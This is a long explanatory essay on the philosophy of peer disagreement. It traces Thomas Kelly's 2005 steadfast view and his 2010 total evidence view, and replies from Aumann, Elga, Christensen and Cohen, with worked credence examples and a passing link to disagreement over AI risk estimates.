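# Thomas Kelly on peer disagreement, and holding firm on AI risk estimates

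## Kelly's 2005 argument that a peer's disagreement need not move you

Peer disagreement is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. It arises when two people who are equally well placed to answer a question discover that they disagree. Suppose two weather forecasters, Ruth and Omar, have studied the same charts and measurements and have been about equally accurate in the past. Ruth thinks it will rain tomorrow, but Omar thinks it will stay dry. They compare notes and find that neither has seen anything the other missed. The problem is whether either of them must now reconsider their forecast.

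Ruth and Omar are epistemic peers on this question, which means they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), is 0.7 and Omar's is 0.3. According to the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should count for as much as your own, so both forecasters should split the difference at 0.5. The charts and measurements are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on whether it will rain. Omar's opinion is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what the charts support or how well Ruth has read them.

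In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments on a question, the mere fact that a peer strongly disagrees does not make it irrational to keep your belief. Philosophers call this kind of position a steadfast view. The paper was an early contribution to work on peer disagreement, which philosophers took up as a group only in this century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). Kelly's examples come mostly from history and philosophy, but people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence are in a similar position, because they have read much of the same material and their estimates can differ more than a hundredfold.

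Kelly grants that you should defer to someone who has evidence you lack, who has gone through the shared evidence carefully while you skimmed it, or who is less biased than you are. He says, for example, that he would defer to a less biased judge if he could not be objective about the quality of his own work. He considers only questions that have a true answer, such as whether Harry Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. He writes about believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement, without assigning numerical probabilities, so the view he opposes is that two peers who disagree should both suspend judgement.

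### The argument from symmetry

The ancient sceptics used disagreement as a reason to suspend judgement, but Kelly takes his main statement of this argument from the nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. If my judgement directly conflicts with yours, Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics*, one of us must be in error. If I have no more reason to suspect the error in your mind than in mine, comparing the two judgements reduces me to "a state of neutrality". Kelly later built a handbook chapter around this passage and remarked there that much of the modern literature can be read as a response to it, as Baghramian, Carter and Cosker-Rowland report in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Disagreement*.

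In the forecasters' case, Ruth cannot point to better training, a better record or an extra chart. An outsider who knew only that two equally good forecasters disagreed would have no reason to back either. So if Ruth backs herself, the argument goes, she seems to be favouring an opinion just because it is hers.

Kelly replies that this description leaves out something relevant. Everything is equal between the forecasters before they look at the charts, but then at least one of them reads the charts badly. How well a person has weighed the evidence on a given occasion plainly should affect how much anyone credits that person's opinion, so after a misreading they are no longer equal. Anyone who insists from the outset that all the relevant considerations are equal is assuming what the sceptic needs to prove. The outsider is also a poor model for Ruth, because she has seen the charts and the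 outsider has not.

Ruth can say all this and still call Omar her peer. Kelly points out that equally skilled chess players do not draw every game. Sometimes one of them wins decisively, and nobody concludes from a single game that the loser is the weaker player. Likewise, Ruth only has to think that she has done better than Omar with this set of charts, not that she is the better forecaster or that he is more likely than she is to make a mistake next time.

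Omar can say the same thing. Kelly accepts this and replies that which of them is reasonable will typically depend on which conclusion the evidence supports. Much of the later dispute is about whether that answer is acceptable. It is close to obvious if you think rational belief is belief that fits the evidence. But it will seem unhelpful to anyone who thinks Ruth should be able to apply a standard of rationality from her own position, without first settling who is right about the rain.

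### Why Aumann's theorem does not settle the matter

A mathematical result also seems to show that rational people cannot keep disagreeing with each other. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives to the event before receiving any particular information, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

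Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately watches one toss. The person who sees heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the person who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each has watched four tosses, and one saw three heads and a tail while the other saw three tails and a head. Their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3, but now neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, so one exchange may not bring them to the same figure. The theorem implies that they will reach the same figure if they keep revising and reporting.

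To prove this, call the event A and the shared prior p. Each person's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups. The person knows which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within that group apart. If the posteriors q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge, the true state belongs to a set P that can be divided exactly into either person's groups, and the posteriors are q₁ and q₂ at every state in P. Adding up over the first person's groups in P gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P), and adding up over the second person's gives p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P), so q₁ = q₂.

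That last step works because the same p appears in both equations. Kelly focuses on this assumption of a common prior. He argues that people who share a prior in effect agree in advance about what any piece of evidence would show. If they also update correctly, they will hold identical views whenever they have identical evidence. Ruth and Omar have identical evidence but different views, so either they started from different priors or at least one of them has updated badly. In either case, the theorem does not apply to them. Later work has relaxed some of Aumann's conditions but, according to Kelly, still assumes a common prior.

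Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities, which could be taken as evidence against common priors. He thought this evidence was inconclusive, because people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic bias in working out their posteriors. Kelly says something similar about the chess players, but Aumann was describing how people behave and did not claim that they are right to do it.

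On Kelly's reading, the theorem captures how another person's opinion can stand in for evidence you do not have. The person who saw heads learns about the other toss from the probability the other person reports. Kelly recognizes that this invites a challenge to his own view. If Ruth would have trusted Omar's reading of a chart she had never seen, consistency might seem to require her to keep giving it weight once she sees the chart herself.

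### Merely possible disagreement

Part of Kelly's response is that it can be an accident whether anyone actually disagrees with you. A tyrant might have put all the dissenters to death, and their absence would not support the surviving opinion. So actual disagreement need not be any more troubling than some kinds of merely possible disagreement. Possible dissent should trouble you only if it could be reasonable, since a madman might reject anything. To find out whether anyone could reasonably dissent, you have to examine the reasons they would give. Kelly argues that once you are weighing those reasons, the existence of actual dissenters adds nothing.

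Kelly's main example is Newcomb's Problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Kelly imagines one world in which the philosophers who have studied the problem are about evenly split, and another in which they all take only the closed box. The same arguments are known in both worlds. The philosophers in the second world just happen to have found the case for one box more convincing, and their agreement isn't due to a tyrant or unusual brains. A student in each world works carefully through all the arguments. Kelly finds it extremely dubious that the two students should reach different conclusions, since the one in the unanimous world could reflect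 that reasonable people elsewhere choose both boxes.

Kelly also gives a real example. Hardly any philosopher sincerely believes that nobody can know whether other people have minds, yet nobody treats the shortage of such sceptics as an objection to the sceptical arguments. Kelly thinks that actual opponents are still useful, because people tend to neglect arguments that nobody is making, but that their existence does not make those arguments any stronger.

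In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher David Christensen replies that an actual disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake, while the possibility of one shows only that you could be wrong, which you already knew. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it also shows how much the Newcomb example depends on Kelly's stipulation that the consensus in the second world is a fluke. A student in that world would not normally know this, and if capable people had all reached the same answer independently, she would have some reason to suspect that the arguments for one box were better than they looked to her.

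### Double counting

Kelly accepts that if a generally reasonable peer believes a hypothesis H on the basis of evidence E, that belief is some evidence that E supports H. But he doubts whether it is also evidence for H itself when you already have E.

Suppose Ruth is undecided about whether it will rain and hears that a colleague expects it to. She could list the falling pressure, the satellite images and the colleague's opinion as reasons to expect rain. But the colleague would list only the pressure and the images. He does not treat his own belief as a further reason, since it is just the conclusion he drew from them. If Ruth adds his belief to her list, she appears to be counting the pressure and the images twice.

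Kelly compares this with an insurance company that charges a driver more for being a teenager. The practice makes sense while the company knows nothing else about the driver, because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly. If the company had direct access to the facts about how recklessly this teenager drives, it would learn nothing more from the driver's age, and a surcharge for age would count the same risk twice. Statisticians say that the direct facts "screen off" the age. Kelly suggests that having all of a peer's evidence may screen off the peer's opinion in the same way.

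The comparison is weaker than it looks because the insurer in the example has the fact it wanted to estimate, whereas Ruth has only charts. She may have misread them, and Omar's opinion bears on whether she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection that when a forensic expert concludes that the laboratory evidence points to the defendant's guilt, that conclusion seems to add to the evidence and not merely repeat it. Kelly did not call the argument decisive even in 2005, and he gave up the doubt behind it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010, abridged in 2011). Others have made the opposite charge, including Gregory Lewis, who argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that one risks counting the first-order evidence twice.

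### If opinions do count as evidence

Kelly therefore has a fallback that does not depend on double counting. Suppose that E really does support H. You see this and believe H, while I misjudge E and believe not-H. Then we meet. Our total evidence now consists of three things:

- the original evidence E
- the fact that you believe H on the basis of E
- the fact that I believe not-H on the basis of E

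If both opinions count as evidence about H and carry equal weight, they offset each other, and E remains. Kelly concludes that if H was more probable than not-H on E alone, it is still more probable on the total evidence. So even someone who treats peers' opinions as evidence has no general reason to suspend judgement.

Suppose the charts alone make rain four times as likely as not, a credence of 0.8, and a competent forecaster's opinion triples the odds of whichever outcome the forecaster predicts. Ruth's opinion and Omar's then cancel, and the credence stays at 0.8. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Matheson objects that if opinions are evidence, Ruth's own opinion was already part of her evidence before she met Omar. In that case she should have started at odds of twelve to one, or about 0.92, and Omar's opinion should bring her down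 to 0.8. She therefore has to change her credence, although she does not have to suspend judgement.

A more damaging objection challenges the assumption that Ruth can still rely on E to support H. She and Omar disagree about what E supports, and their disagreement might give both of them reason to suspend judgement about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Feldman and Matheson for the further step that someone who suspends judgement about whether the evidence supports H should also suspend judgement about H. If that step is sound, the fallback fails. Kelly can resist the objection only by holding that E still supports H for Ruth even while a peer sincerely denies that it does.

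### Who may hold firm

Kelly's argument allows only the person who judged the evidence correctly to hold firm. Sincerity, effort and confidence are not enough. If the charts really do favour rain, Ruth may go on believing in rain after she hears from Omar, but Omar is not entitled to go on believing that it will stay dry. His belief was already unreasonable before they met, and the charts themselves should change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Right Reasons View.

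Feeling that you got it right doesn't show that you did. Kelly writes that people are extremely fallible about what their evidence supports. In his later essay, he adds that dogmatically missing the merits of someone's argument might seem, from the inside, just like facing an argument that has none. Ruth and Omar may feel equally sure and have taken equal care, but at most one of them is permitted to hold firm. They can't find out which by consulting the principle. They would have to go back to the charts, and Kelly acknowledges how hard that can be: "here as elsewhere, life is difficult". Both may also have misread the charts. If the evidence supports a credence of about 0.5, then Ruth at 0.7 and Omar at 0.3 should both move, and should have done so before either had heard of the other.

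## The 2010 revision: the total evidence view

In 2005, Kelly argued that whether a forecaster could hold firm depended on whether she had read the charts correctly. In his 2010 paper, he still rejects the equal weight view, but he no longer thinks that someone who has read the charts correctly can ignore a peer who has misread them. He now argues that what you are justified in believing after a disagreement depends on what your total evidence supports, which includes the charts and both forecasters' opinions. He calls this the total evidence view.

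Kelly also switches from belief and disbelief to credences, because splitting the difference is hard without them. No attitude lies halfway between an atheist's disbelief and an agnostic's suspended judgement. But he notes that if the agnostic's credence that God exists is 0.5 and the atheist's is 0.1, they can both move to 0.3.

### How the charts drop out

The forecasters can illustrate Kelly's main argument against equal weighting. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 0.8 and Omar's is 0.2. Suppose also that 0.2 is the right response to the charts, and that Omar chose it because he saw this. Before they talk, only Ruth ought to change her mind, but once they have talked, the equal weight view requires each of them to move by 0.3, to 0.5.

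Kelly accepts some of this. He thinks Ruth should lower her estimate a lot, as she should have done before she met Omar, and Omar should probably raise his a little. But he finds it implausible that they should move equally far. After they talk, their evidence consists of the charts and the fact that Ruth arrived at 0.8 and Omar at 0.2. If the right answer is now 0.5 whatever the charts support, the charts no longer affect what Ruth and Omar should believe.

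An outsider who knew only the two opinions could sensibly adopt 0.5. Perhaps Ruth and Omar could too, if they had forgotten the charts and remembered only their figures. Kelly objects that equal weighting treats people who still have the evidence like people who have lost it. He compares Ruth and Omar to someone who notices that two of her beliefs are inconsistent. She doesn't always have to abandon both, since one may be well supported and the other not.

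A defender of equal weighting could reply that the charts still count, because they shaped both opinions. If they had pointed more strongly to rain, two competent forecasters would probably have given higher figures. But Kelly's objection is that once the figures are fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, the charts can no longer affect the answer.

### Bootstrapping

Another objection, which Kelly credits to Aaron Bronfman, concerns two peers who make similar mistakes. Suppose the charts support a credence of 0.3, but Ruth arrives at 0.7 and Omar at 0.9. They both accept the equal weight view, so they settle on 0.8. On that view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence, and being any less confident would be unreasonable. Kelly imagines each peer asking the other for evidence and hearing the same weak considerations, which favour the opposite conclusion. It is hard to see how this exchange could make their unreasonable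 confidence reasonable.

The defender might say that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable credence but not sufficient, because you must also have judged the original evidence correctly. Kelly answers by returning to the case where Omar was right and Ruth was wrong. Both would end up at 0.5 with the same evidence, yet only Omar's credence would be reasonable. The philosopher Jim Pryor suggested to him that the equal weight view could apply only to people who have judged the evidence correctly. The view would then require Omar to move towards Ruth's mistaken figure, but would not require Ruth to move towards his correct one. Kelly sees no good reason to exempt her.

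Kelly then extends the objection to a person who has not yet heard anyone else's opinion. He asks why, if the opinions of four, three or two peers settle what is rational, the opinion of one should not. Ruth, alone with the charts, would then be rational to hold 0.7 simply because she had arrived at it, and equally rational to hold 0.6 if she had arrived at that. Believing something would be no different from believing it rationally. This step is less secure than the two-person case, because a lone forecaster has no disagreement to resolve, and a defender of equal weighting could say that it applies only to disagreements.

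### The litmus paper objection

Someone's opinion is evidence for you when you take it to be a reliable sign of how things are, just as litmus paper turning red is evidence of an acid. Kelly therefore asks why, once two peers disagree, their opinions should be the only evidence that counts.

Kelly imagines building a weather machine. When the machine is in a certain state, it rains the next day 70 per cent of the time, and he and his peers are about equally reliable. Enough evidence of other kinds can outweigh the machine's reading. Kelly argues that on the equal weight view, such evidence could not similarly outweigh a peer's opinion, even though both are connected to the weather in much the same way. A defender could call the machine a peer, but Kelly thinks this is a desperate move, and nobody would say that an indicator such as litmus paper has beliefs.

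The comparison makes it hard to claim that opinions are a privileged kind of evidence. But Omar's opinion is a judgement about the charts, which a machine's reading need not be, so adding his opinion to the charts brings back the worry about double counting. The litmus paper example doesn't show how to combine an opinion with the evidence behind it.

### The uniqueness thesis

These cases assume that the charts support exactly one credence. The uniqueness thesis is the general claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a given proposition rational. Kelly thinks it is false, and he explains why it matters with a case in which two people have the same evidence. One has a credence of 0.7 and the other has a slightly lower one. Both credences are perfectly reasonable, and both people recognise this.

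On the equal weight view, both must still revise. Kelly sees no reason why they should, since neither has made a mistake and both already knew that the other figure was acceptable. He thinks the best reply for a defender of the view is that the case is impossible, because if 0.7 is right then anything lower is too cautious. But that is the uniqueness thesis, so he concludes that anyone who accepts equal weighting is committed to it.

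Kelly regards the thesis as an extreme commitment. For a Bayesian, who represents rational belief with probabilities, it would mean that only one set of priors is rational and that the slightest departure from it is a failure of rationality. Orthodox Bayesians allow any priors that obey the laws of probability, and even Bayesians who want stricter rules typically don't want them that strict. The thesis is most plausible for all-or-nothing belief, but equal weighting needs it to hold for credences. Kelly has doubts even about all-or-nothing belief. If the evidence is only just strong enough to justify expecting rain, he thinks a slightly more cautious person who waits for slightly more evidence isn't necessarily less reasonable.

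Kelly does not argue directly against the thesis in the 2010 paper, though in *Online Papers* he describes a later essay, "Evidence Can Be Permissive", that does. He thinks that if the thesis is false, two peers can sometimes both be reasonable while giving each other's opinion no weight, and the equal weight view fails at once. But he recognises that the arguments for the thesis are formidable, so he grants it for the sake of argument and looks for objections to the equal weight view that would work even if the thesis were true. The total evidence view does not depend on whether the thesis is true.

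In *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, Christensen disputes the link between the uniqueness thesis and conciliationism, the broader family of views on which peer disagreement generally requires you to move towards the peer. Evidence might permit a range of credences without permitting both 0.8 and 0.2, so a wide disagreement could still suggest that someone had reasoned badly. You might also move towards a peer because you expect her opinions to be as accurate as yours, whether or not they are rational. As Christensen points out, a thermometer does not have to be rational to give you a reason to revise your view of the temperature. He also notes that Adam Elga, a leading defender of equal weighting, has said that his version does not commit him to uniqueness. These points weaken Kelly's claim that equal weighting requires such an extreme thesis, but they don't affect his other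 objections, which he designed to work even if the thesis is true.

### What Kelly gave up

To show that his 2005 position needed changing, Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a conjecture on which nobody had grounds for a firm opinion. She correctly recognises that her proof is sound, so she is practically certain of the result. She shows the proof to a colleague, who examines it very carefully and declares it unsound. She then shows it to a second colleague, a third and a fourth, making sure that they do not influence each other. They all reject it, and eventually so does the rest of the profession.

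Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. Her colleagues' judgement is misleading, but "misleading evidence is evidence nonetheless". He argues that even the first colleague's opinion must count for something. If she could give it no weight, she would be just as certain when she met the second colleague, and could dismiss that opinion for the same reason, and so on for everyone in the profession.

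In a note, Kelly gives up the doubt behind his double-counting argument. He now writes that higher-order evidence is typically relevant to the disputed claim, even for someone who has all the first-order evidence, and he calls this "a departure from the earlier skeptical attitude".

His reason is that people cannot see with complete clarity whether they have reasoned well. If the mathematician gives her colleague no weight, she is in effect treating it as certain that the mistake is his. Kelly thinks she should not be certain of this even though it is true. He compares her to someone who chooses between two job offers while drunk. Being drunk should make that person less confident of the choice even if the reasoning was flawless, though it is not a reason for or against either job.

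She does not have to treat the question as open after one rejection. Kelly says that a genuine proof is extremely strong evidence, and that one colleague's failure to appreciate it does not easily outweigh it. Testimony from people with greater expertise might weigh more heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* considers expert mathematicians who report a flaw too subtle for the prover to detect. Their testimony could arguably leave the prover unjustified in believing the theorem.

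If the mathematician lowers her confidence in the theorem but stays sure of the premises it follows from, her credences break a rule of logic. Christensen calls this kind of result "rational toxicity", because the most rational response to the evidence violates a rational ideal. He discusses it as a worry about conciliatory views, but Kelly's verdict on the mathematician has the same consequence, so Kelly can't easily use it against equal weighting.

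### How the two kinds of evidence combine

Kelly offers no fixed ratio between first-order and higher-order evidence. He thinks it is a mistake to ask in general which counts for more, because either may be much stronger than the other in a particular case. *Formulating Theories of Peer Disagreement* (2011), a short blog post, makes a related point about the name "equal weight view". Kelly can agree that Ruth's opinion and Omar's count equally as opinions. Someone who ignores both opinions also gives them equal weight, namely none. The dispute is about how much the opinions count compared with the charts.

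Kelly now argues that when opinion is evenly split, adding the two opinions to the charts increases the share of the total evidence that favours suspending judgement. The reasonable credence therefore moves towards 0.5, although it normally stops short. He thus rejects his fallback position from 2005, which was that the opinions cancel out and only the charts matter.

This explanation is doubtful, because balanced evidence doesn't generally have that effect. If a fingerprint points to a suspect and two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, their testimony may cancel out. Kelly gives a better reason when he discusses the mathematician. A peer's disagreement makes it less certain that you read the evidence correctly.

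Kelly does not give a calculation, but a simple one shows how this could work. In the case where the charts support 0.2, suppose Omar ends up 75 per cent confident that his reading is correct and gives the remaining 25 per cent to Ruth's. His credence in rain should then be 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Ruth has the same total evidence, so she should also be at 0.35, which requires her to move three times as far as he does. Omar would arrive at 0.5, as the equal weight view requires, if he gave the two readings equal chances, and would stay at 0.2 if he were certain of his own.

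So Kelly's disagreement with the equal weight view is about whether Omar may trust his own reading more than Ruth's when he has no independent reason to think he is the better forecaster. Kelly thinks he may. When you recognise that your evidence supports a conclusion, you are also justified in thinking that it does. Kelly calls this upward epistemic push, and he argues that the justification cannot always depend on further evidence. In downward epistemic push, doubts about what the evidence supports reduce your confidence in the conclusion. Omar is subject to both, but Ruth cannot have recognised that the charts support 0.8, because they do not. Kelly does not think that feeling equally certain would make them equally justified.

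Omar may have no way to persuade Ruth of this. Telling her that he read the charts better would be pointless, since that is what they disagree about. Kelly replies that evidence can be good even if it can't persuade a generally reasonable person, because such people have lapses and blind spots. He admits that the opposite idea has some appeal, and that a more thorough defence of his view would have to explain it away.

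With enough peers, their opinions can outweigh all the other evidence. Kelly imagines infinitely many peers who independently study a finite body of evidence and divide exactly evenly. He thinks they should all suspend judgement, even if the evidence itself favours one side. He also thinks that if many generally reliable peers independently commit the same fallacy, it will typically be reasonable for them to believe the conclusion once they compare notes. His bootstrapping objection is therefore only that two people are too few for their agreement to make a badly supported belief reasonable.

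The reverse happens in another example. Your group is splitting a restaurant bill evenly, and you correctly work out that each person owes $43. A friend who is normally as good at arithmetic as you are says $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can more or less dismiss that answer. Christensen and Elga agree, and each explains why equal weighting does not apply here. Kelly does not assess their explanations, but he thinks his own is simpler. On his account, your evidence about the bill is so strong that your friend's opinion makes almost no difference.

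### Opinions with a common source

Kelly argues that large numbers of opinions matter only to the extent that people reached them independently. This is his answer to two worries about the total evidence view. If many opinions can overwhelm the first-order evidence, the view might seem to require agnosticism about every question on which large numbers of capable people are divided. It might also mean that philosophers should reject scepticism about other minds because it is unpopular, a conclusion Kelly had resisted in 2005.

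Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted an important distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it, as did Harvard's leading philosopher. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. He thought students in both places had been especially impressed by the reasons their teachers gave them in person.

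Kelly concludes that Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on both sides. His reason is that if a student holds a view because the teacher holds it, the student's opinion adds nothing to the teacher's. Following a teacher need not make a student less reliable, and a student with a good teacher may do better that way.

Suppose Omar starts with odds of four to one that he has read a chart correctly, and five forecasters then read it the other way. If they reached their opinions independently and each opinion triples the odds against him, the odds become 243 to 4 against, and he has less than a 2 per cent chance of being right. If all five are repeating one teacher's reading, the odds against him triple only once, to four to three in his favour, or about a 57 per cent chance.

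People can also fail to be independent without influencing each other. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with pointing out that if you know two people will respond to the same evidence in the same way, you should count their shared view only once. Kelly leaves it to psychologists and sociologists to find out how independently people form their views. Until someone has done that for a particular controversy, it is unclear on the total evidence view how much a headcount should matter.

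### Why the horse race does not favour equal weighting

Kelly thinks much of the appeal of equal weighting comes from cases like a very close horse race. Two people with equally good eyesight stand side by side at the finish. It looks to one of them as if horse A finished just ahead, and to the other as if horse B did. Once they learn that they disagree, it seems obvious that both should suspend judgement.

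Kelly agrees, but he points out that the two spectators began with different evidence. One had a visual impression of A in front, and the other of B in front. When they pool these impressions, their total evidence favours neither horse, so the total evidence view also requires them to suspend judgement. The case therefore does not support equal weighting over Kelly's view. He says much the same about two equally reliable thermometers that show different temperatures, if the readings are the only evidence available. Peers who have discussed their reasons can also examine how each of them reached an answer.

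Kelly treats some sums in the same way. Two people add ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone reads them out, and one gets 5,863 while the other gets 5,883. Neither remembers the individual numbers, so their only evidence is two answers from equally reliable people, and Kelly thinks they should split the difference. If they go back over the written list and still disagree, he thinks the one whose reasoning is sound can be relatively confident. But he admits that it is unclear what counts as evidence in mathematics, so it is also unclear how his view applies to many calculations.

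His treatment of the horse race also depends on clearly separating shared evidence from private evidence. Some philosophers hold that all evidence consists of a person's own mental states, and Kelly acknowledges that on this view two peers never literally share any. A defender of equal weighting could add that an argument may look sound to one philosopher and unsound to another, much as a different horse seemed to each spectator to have won. If these impressions are also evidence, many more disagreements will resemble the horse race than Kelly allows.

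## Defences of equal weighting and the replies, 2007 to 2026

Kelly's objections to equal weighting are about a single disagreement, while the best-known argument for it is about two peers who keep disagreeing. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, which appeared in print in 2007, Elga (2006) imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You have no reason beforehand to think either of you is the better judge, and nobody tells you which horses won. Suppose that, each time you disagreed, you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right. After twenty disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about fourteen. If the disagreements were independent, you could be about 95 per cent confident of having been right in most of them.

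You would then have good grounds for thinking yourself the better judge, just from comparing your answers with your friend's. Elga thinks this is absurd even if you really are the better judge. He argues that the same holds when two people assess a claim on shared evidence. So when a peer disagrees with you, you should think the two of you equally likely to be right.

Elga defines a peer differently from Kelly. He counts your friend as your peer if you think that, should you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken. When you do disagree, he thinks you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking the question through, that you would be right in a disagreement of this kind. This rule allows for the circumstances of the disagreement, so if you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you can favour your own answer on a hot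 day.

He deals with an absurd answer to a restaurant bill, like the $450 share in Kelly's example, in the same way. The circumstances include the fact that you find the answer insane, and you would have expected to be right in a disagreement like that. They can't include the details of your calculation, because the rule would then only require you to take account of everything you know.

### Repeated disagreements

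The track-record argument works best against a rule that lets you favour yourself whenever a peer disagrees, and Kelly's total evidence view has no such rule. It lets Ruth favour her reading of the charts only if she has read them well, and only as far as the total evidence allows.

Kelly also replies that it is sometimes reasonable to demote a peer because of repeated disagreement. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), adapts Kelly's example to a meteorology seminar. You disagree about one claim with another student, whom you barely know but who has seemed sensible. You then find that you disagree about many other claims, most of them unrelated. In Kelly's version, the evidence also supports your opinions rather than the other student's. It seems reasonable to conclude that you are better at judging this kind of evidence, and to regain most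 of your confidence in the first claim.

Christensen agrees, but argues that someone who gives peers equal weight can say the same. You may believe that a few people are hopeless at meteorology and be especially sure that you are not one of them. He compares this to being sure that your almanac is a good one when 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time and the rest are right 1 per cent of the time.

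Given these figures, and assuming that every entry is either true or false and that errors are independent, your confidence in your entry should fall from 98 per cent to about 60 per cent when a stranger's almanac first contradicts it. After a second contradiction, there is about an 86 per cent chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one. After seventeen, this is practically certain, and you can again trust the entry it first contradicted.

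Kelly's example therefore doesn't refute equal weighting if you had independent reasons to trust yourself more. Without such reasons, he and Elga still disagree. Kelly can say that, unlike a spectator who saw each race once, someone who has followed the arguments has more evidence than two lists of answers. But you can use that evidence only if you can tell your good reasoning from your bad, and the disagreements give you some reason to doubt that you can.

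### The Independence principle

Christensen thinks the two sides differ most deeply over whether you may use your own reasoning about a disputed question to assess someone who disagrees with you. His Independence principle forbids it. Ruth may discount Omar's forecast because he was drunk when he made it, but not because the charts, as she reads them, show rain and he must therefore have misread them. If that second reason were allowed, a beginner could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

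The principle seems to give the wrong answer when you have been extremely careful. Suppose you work out your share of a bill on paper, check it several times with a calculator and always get $43. Your friend seems to have taken the same care but says $45. Many people feel that you should hardly change your mind, and the obvious reason is that you are so sure of $43.

Christensen finds another reason. Two people who were both this careful would almost never sincerely announce different answers, so something strange has probably happened. One of you may be joking, lying or on drugs, and you can rule these out more easily for yourself than for your friend. This reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43, and you could have gone through it before you saw the bill. If you had both done the sum once in your heads, an ordinary slip would be the most likely explanation, and you couldn't rule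 that out for yourself.

Kelly later objected that this is too artificial. Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), illustrates the objection with Rory, whose colleague Max is normally her peer on common historical knowledge but denies that the Black Death ever happened. The natural reason to dismiss Max is the overwhelming evidence that it did. Justin replies that the principle should exclude only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question, so Rory cannot appeal to common historical knowledge but can appeal to a detailed article she has just read. Justin acknowledges that this may not work if Max has read the same article. This is a serious gap, because the dispute with Kelly is about people who share their evidence.

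### Whether equal weighting throws evidence away

The Independence principle seems open to Kelly's complaint that the original evidence stops mattering once two peers have compared credences. Christensen discusses this complaint using Kelly's case in which one peer starts at 0.2, the credence the evidence supports, the other starts at 0.8, and equal weighting moves both to 0.5. He calls the first peer Right and the second Wrong.

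Christensen agrees with Kelly that Right and Wrong are not equally rational at 0.5. But he says equal weighting only tells them how to respond to one piece of evidence, their disagreement. Right had judged everything else correctly, so 0.5 is now rational for her. Wrong had misjudged the original evidence, which gives him a separate reason to move further. Christensen thinks a rule about disagreement can't be expected to correct every other mistake as well.

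Kelly put another puzzle to Christensen in conversation. After Right and Wrong meet, both have the original evidence and know the two opinions. If they then hold the same credence, how can it be rational for only one of them? Christensen answers that the same fact can matter differently to different people. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you have taken a drug that impairs your algebra without your noticing, you should be less sure of your answer to an algebra problem, but other people have no reason to doubt theirs.

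Similarly, Wrong's opinion is a check on Right's reasoning, but Right's own opinion is not. Both have the same evidence for 0.2, but Right's peer disagrees with that estimate and Wrong's peer agrees with it. Christensen accepts that an equally capable third person who saw the evidence should end up below 0.5, because she would have one peer on each side. He thinks Kelly's answer is correct for her but not for Right.

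Kelly had argued that two balanced opinions would move a well-supported credence towards 0.5, but not all the way. Christensen replies with the example of a painting that looks red. You then read on a sign that half the paintings in the exhibition are white but lit to look exactly like the red ones. The sign favours neither colour, yet your credence that the painting is red should now be 0.5. Balanced evidence can therefore cancel the support you started with. The example doesn't show that a peer's disagreement always does this, because Right can go back over the evidence, whereas looking at the painting again won't help.

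Christensen has a better argument, based on arithmetic. If you have correctly worked out that your share is $43, the figures on the bill guarantee that answer. If you gave those figures full weight, your friend's disagreement wouldn't matter. Yet almost everyone agrees that it should matter if you did the sum in your head, so you must partly set aside your own reasoning. The same seems to apply to the mathematician in Kelly's 2010 paper. Her proof guarantees the theorem, so her colleagues can reduce her confidence only if she partly sets the proof aside. Kelly would then need to explain how far she should set it aside.

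### What the mistaken peer should believe

In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen accepts that you should believe what your total evidence supports, and argues that this is why Right should move to 0.5. He begins with a case in which both peers' credences are rational. He says they should still split the difference, because two credences can be equally rational without being equally accurate, and neither peer has a reason to think their own is more accurate.

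Kelly says that Right should not split the difference if Wrong's credence is irrational. If Cohen is correct about the first case, what Right should do would then depend on whether Wrong is irrational. But Cohen argues that Right can't tell this from her evidence. If she could, she would be free to ignore Wrong. And a fact she can't learn from her evidence can't affect how she should respond to that evidence.

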